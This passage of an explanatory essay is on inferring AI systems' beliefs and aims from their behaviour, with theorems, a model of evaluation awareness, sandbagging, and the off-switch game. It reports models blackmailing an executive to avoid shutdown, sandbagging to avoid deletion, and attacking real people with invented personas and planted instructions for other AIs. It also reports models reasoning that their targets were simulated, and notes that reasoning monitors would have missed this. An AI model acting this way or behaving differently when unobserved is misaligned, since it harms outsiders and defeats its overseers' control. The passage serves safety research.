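The error shrinks as one over the square root of the chain length. If *P* is 0.7 and the agent succeeds 90 per cent as often as it could, the error is at most 0.07 for chains of 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for chains of 10,001. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the error for the longer chains is at most about 0.02.

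The guarantee can be too loose to be useful for rare events. Suppose the command wipes a disk once in 1,000 runs. With 101 sub-goals and the more successful agent, the estimate could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned about a rare disaster.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a table. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

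Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's performance assumption, but the average error still fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the chain length.

Chains of steps matter because an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about probabilities. To pick the action most likely to succeed on the next step, it needs to know only which action that is, not how likely any action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that watching such an agent does not allow an analyst to put even rough limits on the probabilities.

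### True facts or the agent's beliefs?

Both theorems recover facts about the environment from an agent's competence. They do not cover an agent that performs badly because its beliefs are false, though this is often the case that matters to a safety analyst.

Richens and colleagues show how to adapt their result by assuming that the agent's policy would do well if the agent's own model were true, whether or not it does well in reality. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. This assumption is weaker than Savage's axioms, since the agent can plan imperfectly and need not rank every option. But it still requires that the agent has a world-model and acts on it fairly consistently. Recovering a model from an agent's policy also does not prove that the agent uses a model to plan.

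### Why behaviour cannot separate beliefs from aims

So far, the analyst has known what the agent wants. Suppose the analyst does not know whether the database agent cares as much about lost data as its owner does. An overconfident agent is 99.5% sure that no data will be lost and counts the whole loss, so it starts asking at a loss of 200, where its expected loss is 0.005 × 200 = 1. A careless agent is 90% sure but counts only a twentieth of the loss. It counts a loss of 200 as 10, so it also starts asking there, where its expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The two agents act the same at every level of loss, so the analyst cannot distinguish them by changing the stakes.

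Changing the probabilities would distinguish the two agents. Suppose the analyst tells both agents that one table in ten is now certain to be needed and the rest are as before. The overconfident agent's probability that a given table is needed rises from 0.005 to about 0.105, so it asks once the loss exceeds about 10. The careless agent's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and it keeps deleting until the loss exceeds about 105.

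This test works only if both agents update correctly on the new information and then choose the best option given their own beliefs and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases, false beliefs and limits on foresight. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An analyst who knows what the agent does in every situation therefore still cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

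A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They found three useless explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does.
- It wants to do exactly what it does.
- It wants to avoid doing what it does, but always picks the worst action for that purpose.

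Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length. For example, the database agent might want to destroy the company's data but always choose the option that serves this aim worst. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the useless ones. They base this partly on how hard people have found it to describe human biases.

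Their paper is about learning what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent. People deal with this problem every day by assuming that others are roughly rational and want fairly familiar things. An analyst can make similar assumptions about an AI system, perhaps based on how its developers trained it, but cannot confirm them by watching the system.

### Predicting a grounded system in a new environment

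An analyst who assumes that a system is rational, and who knows its aims, may still be unable to predict it in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much the analyst can predict. They assume that the system maximises a utility between 0 and 1 according to its own causal model. They also assume that it is grounded in the environment where the analyst has watched it, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of every decision *d* match the true effects:

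$$\hat P_d(V)=P_d(V)$$

Here *V* stands for all the variables in the model, *P̂* for the system's probabilities and *P* for the true ones. Grounding is a plausible assumption in an environment where the system learned by trial and error, but it does not extend to other environments.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types. Nobody can observe a patient's type, so the data include only blood pressure and whether the patient recovers.

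| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

B works for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that makes everybody's blood pressure high. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high.

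Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit all the data. In one, B would cure 80 per cent of the patients on the drug and A would cure 20 per cent. In the other, B would cure 40 per cent and A 80 per cent. An AI would have behaved identically so far with either model, but it would now choose treatment B with the first and treatment A with the second.

Bellot and colleagues use the preference gap to find out what the analyst can still predict. This is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another in the new environment, according to the system's own model. The analyst does not know that model and so calculates the lowest gap that any model consistent with the data allows.

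The 40 per cent of patients who already had high blood pressure all recover with B, and half recover with A. In the worst case for B, the other 60 per cent all recover with A and none recover with B. Then 40 per cent of all patients recover with B and 80 per cent with A, a gap of −0.4 for B over A. In the worst case for A, the other 60 per cent all recover with B and none recover with A. Then 20 per cent of all patients recover with A and 100 per cent with B, a gap of −0.8 for A over B.

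The analyst can rule out a treatment only if the lowest gap in favour of the other treatment is above zero. Neither treatment's lowest gap is above zero, so the AI might choose either one.

A system is weakly predictable if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the analyst can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two are equivalent. Bellot and colleagues proved an exact test of weak predictability for changes that fix a variable at a known value. A system is more likely to pass the test if that value was common in the original environment. If 80 per cent of the patients had already had high blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the lowest gap for B over A would have been 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the analyst could have been sure that the AI would choose B.

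### What loosens or tightens the bounds

The prediction gets worse if the AI's beliefs are only roughly right or if it pursues something slightly different from recovery.

| What the analyst assumes | Lowest gap, B over A | Lowest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and aims at recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI is only approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI aims at a close proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
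| The AI aims at an unknown proxy | −1 | −1 |

For approximate grounding, Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1. They estimated the lowest gaps by sampling many sets of beliefs within that limit. Sampling can miss the most extreme cases, and calculating the lowest gaps directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. In the worst case for B, for example, the AI underestimates B's success by 0.1 and overestimates A's by the same amount among patients who already had high blood pressure.

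A proxy is an aim that the system has picked up instead of the intended one. The medical AI might have its own measure of health, which counts patients as healthy in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the official marker shows recovery. Since the marker shows recovery in 40 per cent of B's patients, the AI counts at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of them all as healthy. But the analyst has assumed nothing about how the AI classifies patients whom the marker shows as ill, so it might count every patient who takes A as healthy. The gap between B and A could therefore be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. If the analyst knows nothing about the proxy, the past data do not help.

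The system may also overlook small differences between options. The lowest gap must then exceed the smallest difference the system reliably acts on, not just zero.

The analyst can tighten the bounds by observing the system in several environments where it is grounded, or by learning more about what causes what. Suppose that nothing else influences both blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI knows this. Patients on the drug should then respond like patients whose blood pressure was already high. B would cure all of them and A would cure half, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also tightens the bounds, provided the AI shares it.

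### When nobody says what has changed

The analyst in the medical example knew that everyone's blood pressure would be high. Suppose instead that the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different. Bellot and colleagues proved that the analyst then cannot rule out any decision, however much data there is from the original environment.

For example, the AI might expect everyone's high blood pressure to become low and low blood pressure to become high. The data would then not cover any patient's condition. Every patient might recover with A and none with B, or the other way round, so the lowest gap is −1 in both directions. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which of these outcomes it would expect.

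Even a little information about the change can help. If the AI will treat older patients, and both it and the analyst know that 90 per cent of them have high blood pressure, the gap for B over A among those patients is at least about −0.55, though the lower limit for A over B is still −1. In the database example, an analyst can't rule out any of the agent's choices from a notice that "logging works differently now", but can use the more specific notice that logging was off in March.

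Some beliefs remain hidden even in the original environment. For example, the analyst may want to know how many patients the AI thinks it harms by choosing B, meaning patients who would have recovered with A but do not recover with B. Among patients with low blood pressure, each treatment cures a number equal to 20 per cent of all patients. B harms nobody if both treatments cure the same people, but harms 20 per cent of all patients if they cure entirely different people. The AI could believe either and still make the same choices. Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour reveals even less about whether a system thinks its decisions are fair, meaning that a person's result would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group.

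### Looking inside the system

Access to a system's internals could help the analyst choose between models that fit the same behaviour. A neural network's output depends on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, so these hold at least as much information as its behaviour does. Richens and Everitt discuss work by Li and colleagues on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training.

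An analyst could try something similar with the medical AI. If its network represents blood pressure in a form that the analyst can find, the analyst could change "low" to "high" for a particular patient and see which treatment the AI chooses.

Richens and colleagues note that such methods may also find knowledge that a system fails to use because it plans badly. However, the methods often rely on a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from the activations, and researchers usually have to decide beforehand which fact to look for. The probe may need retraining when the system or its environment changes. It can also be hard to tell whether the system had the knowledge or the probe computed it. A system's representation of the present state does not by itself show what the system expects its actions to do.

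### Can developers train a system to report its beliefs?

If a system reliably answered questions about its beliefs, analysts would not need to infer them from its actions. Researchers call the problem of training a capable system to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". The hard cases involve facts that developers cannot observe, so they cannot check the system's answers.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If a weather AI reports sunshine on a cloudy day because its instruments gave misleading readings, its report is honest but not truthful.

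Developers cannot see a system's beliefs, so they might reward correct answers and hope for honest ones. Friedl and colleagues gave some basis for this hope by proving that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is honest exactly when it is truthful. However, a system can learn to give correct answers in training without learning to be honest elsewhere.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. Even if the engineer never makes a mistake in training, the system can earn full marks either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. These two rules give different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the evaluator's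 verdict an "evaluation simulator".

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the system can learn the pattern behind them, every system that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. Their impossibility theorem deals with the more favourable case in which the evaluator is always right in training. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if three conditions hold:

- The system earns its reward by agreeing with the evaluator's best guess.
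- The evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others.

The theorem therefore shows that no training method that meets these conditions is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even with perfect feedback. It does not show how likely such methods are to produce dishonest systems, nor does it rule out methods that favour honest systems for some reason other than their answers. Real training methods may well favour some kinds of system, but that would help only if they favoured honest ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback partly on a system's internals, though they do not offer a solution.

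Their framework also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A system that has learned very different concepts might have no variable that corresponds to "unused table". It would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer to a question about an unused table.

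## What follows if the system is unsure whether it is being tested?

The AI in the evaluation game knew that it was in a test, and was wrong only about what the human wanted and could see. Real systems often cannot be certain whether they are being tested. An analyst can treat "this situation is real" like "this table is unused", as a state of the world to which the system assigns a probability.

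### When would a system risk a harmful act?

Let *r* be the system's credence that the situation is real. If it is real, a harmful act gains the system *G*. If it is a test, the act loses the system *L*, perhaps because the developers retrain it or decide not to release it. Holding back is worth 0. The act then has an expected utility of *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L*, which is positive when

$$r>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

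If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, the system acts when its credence that it is not being tested exceeds 0.9. Anything more than a one-in-ten chance of being in a test is therefore enough to make it hold back.

Suppose clues in the developers' tests keep the system's credence at 0.6. It behaves well in all 1,000 tests, as would a system that never commits the act. An analyst who initially put the chance that the system was dangerous at one in five should keep that estimate, because both kinds of system were certain to pass. The results show only that the threshold is at least 0.6, so *L* is at least 1.5 times *G*.

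After release, a small clue could change the system's behaviour. Suppose the system starts at even odds between a test and real use, then notices something ten times as common in real use as in tests, such as years of untidy correspondence. Under Bayes's rule, its credence that it is in real use rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

Developers can try to remove the clues that distinguish tests from real use. If the system cannot tell the two apart, and knows that it can't, its credence that a situation is real should equal the proportion of such situations that are real. With a threshold of 0.9, it never acts as long as more than one situation in ten is a test. Its behaviour in tests would then be a good guide to its behaviour in real use, but only while the developers kept testing at that rate, because its aims would be unchanged.

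A system that dislikes the harmful act itself has a negative *G*, so the act is not worthwhile to it, whatever probability it assigns to being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore distinguishes evaluation awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the system believes it is being tested. A system can be highly aware and still invariant, so an analyst has to measure both to know whether test results are misleading.

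### Hiding abilities to pass a test

A system may also perform badly on purpose to look less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then failed the test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) worked out when sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, is the best policy. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with partly random rewards. Here the agent takes a series of tests for dangerous abilities, and its reward on each test is its score, which is higher for more dangerous answers. If its total score reaches a limit, the developers shut it down and it loses all its reward. Otherwise they release it for *T*′ more tasks without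 supervision, and it can take its most dangerous action every time, for an average reward of μ per task.

Let *D* be the agent's total so far. Passing is worth *D* + *T*′μ, because the agent keeps what it has and can earn the rest after release. Suppose that the safest action raises the chance of passing by at least β compared with any other action, and gives up at most ε in immediate reward. Playing safe is then better when

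$$\beta\,(D+T'\mu)>\varepsilon$$

The longer the unsupervised period, the smaller the improvement in its chances that makes caution worthwhile.

Dyer and colleagues simulated agents with 50 tests and five possible actions, whose average scores ran from 2.4 to 78.4. Each answer scored 0, 10, 20, 50, 70 or 90. An agent might have 150 points before its last test, with a limit of 200 and 100 unsupervised tasks to follow. Passing is then worth 150 + (100 × 78.4) = 7,990 points. Any score of 50 or more on the last test fails the agent, so a riskier action can add at most 20 points if the agent is to pass. The safer action is therefore better if it raises the chance of passing by more than 20/7,990, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

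With a limit of 200, an agent that always took the most dangerous action would typically fail by the third test. The optimal agent soon settled on the safest action. With a limit of 1,000, it took the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then mixed in weaker ones.

An evaluator who sees low scores needs to know whether the system is unable to do better or is choosing not to. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test that tries to distinguish the two from the sequence of scores alone, so it doesn't require access to the system's internals. The sequence can help because a sandbagging agent's choices depend on its running total. An agent that scores highly on eight tests and then gets much worse as it nears the limit has already shown an ability that an incompetent agent lacks. If the limit is so strict that the agent deliberately scores low almost from the start, the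 scores contain much less of this evidence.

The agents in these simulations know the limit and when the tests end. In effect, their credence that the situation is real is 0 for the first 50 tasks and 1 after that. A less certain system might stay cautious after its release. It might also misjudge the limit and reveal more than it intended.

### What models say and what they can tell

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, or by asking it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They cast Claude models and GPT-5 as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the users and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

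Souly and colleagues used a language model to search the records for unprompted mentions of a possible test, then checked the flagged cases by hand. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned one in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent.

For the second measurement, they collected real coding sessions by AISI staff and reran the same tasks in their simulation. They then showed models each pair of sessions and asked which was more likely to be the test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and most of the others did worse than chance. But the models judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real sessions. The simulated surroundings were therefore convincing, and the models recognised the tests mainly by the task. That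 may be unavoidable, since people rarely give models such high-stakes work at present. If they start to, models may become just as suspicious in real use.

The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at recognising the sabotage tests when asked. Two other sets of results show a much wider gap between mentioning a test and recognising one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from IAPS, which cites AISI's testing. Those for Mythos 5 come from 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), where the model had to recognise that the exercise was at least partly a test of its conduct.

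| Model | Mentions the possibility | Recognises the test |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor of Opus 4.6 | 11% | 72% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% |
| Mythos 5 | 2% | 45% |

A model can therefore mention tests less often while getting better at spotting them. It may represent the difference between tests and deployment internally without writing about it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research.

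Recognition rates are also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Suppose half of all sessions are tests, and a model recognises 80 per cent of them but also mistakes 10 per cent of real sessions for tests. When it judges a session to be real, the chance that it is right is 82 per cent (0.45/0.55). If its credence matched that figure, a model that needed a credence of 0.9 to act would still hold back. If it also mistook 80 per cent of real sessions for tests, its judgements would not help it tell the two apart.

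UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A system can raise a possibility that it thinks unlikely, so this does not mean that its credence was 0.96. But in the threshold model, a credence just over 0.1 that it is being tested is enough to change what the system does. The tests may still represent how it behaves in real use if it is just as suspicious there, but they may not if it is suspicious only in tests.

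### Does suspicion change what models do?

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was about to have it shut down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test.

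The difference is in the direction the threshold model predicts, but the AI system itself sorted the runs into tests and non-tests. Whatever led it to call a run a test may also have made blackmail less likely in some other way. Experiments that change the system's awareness directly are better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

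Developers have started to look for this effect inside their models. cheema reports that Anthropic had an investigator review test records using interpretability tools, and a judge score how strongly signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a particular choice. The judge found a connection in 43 per cent of the records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether the awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much.

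It is hard to tell whether newer models have improved if they are also more likely to suspect a test. In 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party unrelated to its task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the two models with lower rates were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. The same doubt applies to Souly and colleagues' finding that none of their models sabotaged any research, since a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

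### When a system thinks that nothing is real

So far, suspecting a test has made harmful acts less attractive. The opposite happens if the system thinks that the people its actions affect are simulated. Suppose a system values finishing its task at *v* and counts harm to real people as a loss of *H*. It expects no penalty in a simulation. A harmful shortcut is worth *v* − *rH*, so the system takes it when

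$$r<\frac{v}{H}$$

If *v* is 10 and *H* is 100, the system acts only when its credence that the people are real is below 0.1. Its behaviour therefore depends on what sort of test it suspects. It has a reason to behave well if it suspects a test of its conduct, but it may see no need for care if it believes it is in a test of hacking skill with simulated targets.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that seemed at first to be examples of this error. They took place over seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, but did not say which systems it was allowed to attack.

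Three of the models had quite different accounts of where they were:

- Mythos 5 published the malicious package described earlier while writing that everything was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record, however, it usually carried on with the attack.
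- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was within reach. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to have believed that its targets were part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but barely changed its actions, and it stood down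 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A mistaken belief could still be part of the explanation, but under the formula an analyst would also have to make an assumption about how much weight Mythos 5 gave to harm. If it continued until its credence that the situation was real reached 0.95, then *v*/*H* was 0.95, so it counted the harm as only about 5 per cent worse than failing the task. A system that gave harm much more weight would have stopped at a much lower credence. Anthropic calls this side of the problem recklessness. Consistent with this, when Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way.

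### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI also had an incident that month, during a test in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, staff wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. They had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Seven models made 122 attempts in total at a challenge on two simulated networks.

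On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

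Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. A Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

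The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to solve the challenge. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

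The Mythos 5 agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. But it had worked out that the site hosting the project was real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A single credence *r* for the whole situation is too coarse to describe this, so a model of the agent needs separate probabilities for whether the website is real and whether the person behind the account is real.

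### What the replay found

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let Mythos 5 continue from there for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the results of its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm and whether the rules allowed one.

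After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Its conduct did not change, and with all 16 edits it still attacked in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in the replay also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which often noted that it might be in an alignment test. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

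### Can a mistaken belief explain the attack?

A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated is not enough to explain the agent's attack. If it were, stronger evidence that the maintainer was real should have made the agent attack less often, but the edits changed its answers and not its actions.

The answers may not have revealed the belief on which the agent acted. The replay was a simulation, and the agent may have noticed. But in the 100 separate exercises, also simulated, Mythos 5 stated more often that the services it reached were real than that they were simulated.

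Another possibility is that the agent did not weigh the harm at all. Across the models in the replay, the written reasoning considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack. An agent that never considers whether the maintainer is real will not respond to evidence about it, although it may give a sensible answer when somebody raises the question. The explicit ban worked much better than the facts about the maintainer, and clues about permission likewise had a large effect on Opus 4.7. Both results suggest that these models were more responsive to what they were allowed to do than to whom they would hurt. (Järviniemi and colleagues added the ban on top of all 16 edits, so the replay doesn't show how well it would work alone.)

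They favour a third explanation, "motivated reasoning", in which the agent concludes that its targets are simulated because that conclusion lets it finish the task. This would be a more serious problem for the decision model, because an analyst cannot estimate beliefs and aims separately if the aims influence the beliefs. Correcting one false belief may not help, because the agent can find another reason to continue.

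There is some good evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of them supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers keep such files too. The one-sidedness alone is weak evidence, because the maintainer was human and more of the invalid arguments were bound to support the false conclusion. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same developer, and that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

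Anthropic found something similar in its own incident. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the results of individual commands were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been at the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agent had also read that it was in a simulation, which should have made it less confident that the internet was real. Anthropic looked for the cause of the bias in the model's training but found no definite one.

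Such reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that check an agent's work. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation.

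In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot show whether they would have stopped if the surroundings had been real.

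## Does a system that is unsure what people want let them switch it off?

When AISI's staff saw what their agents were doing in July 2026, they stopped every run. A system with a goal often has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a system can still have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want. A person's decision to use the switch is then evidence that the system was about to do something wrong. The proof assumes ideal conditions, and much of the later work examines what happens when those conditions don't hold.

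### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot wants *U* to be high but does not know what it is, whereas the person does. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person what it would like to do and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

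A rational person allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so the same is true of the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max\big(E[U],\,0\big)$$

Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, and this difference is the value of the information in the person's decision. It equals the 0.4 probability that the action is bad multiplied by the 10 points a bad action would lose.

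Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot strictly prefers to wait as long as it thinks the action could turn out either way. It has no reason to switch itself off. The preference for waiting requires the person's decision to depend on *U*. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, halfway between acting and stopping, and the robot would rather act. The same robot would therefore avoid random interruptions and accept informed ones.

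The game is a simple example of an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system receive the same payoff but only the person knows what determines it. In longer assistance games, the system can learn by watching the person or asking questions, and the person can choose actions that teach it.

### People who make mistakes

If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This exceeds the value of acting, which is 2, only if *e* is below 0.4. For a robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that thinks the action is probably good waits only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability the robot assigns to the action being bad.

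A larger possible loss makes the robot willing to wait for a less reliable person. If the bad action would lose 100, as deleting a needed table did in the database example, the robot that is 95 per cent sure values acting at 4.5 and waiting at 9.5 − 14.5*e*, so it waits for anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

A robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The car has correct information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is very likely to be wrong.

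Their model of human error makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. The probability that the person allows the action is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the *e* in the formula is the mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable the person is. If β is 10, the person misjudges a 10-point action 27 per cent of the time but a 100-point action only about once in 22,000 times. This is probably too generous to people who oversee AI systems, because decisions with a lot at stake can also be hard to judge. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

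$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

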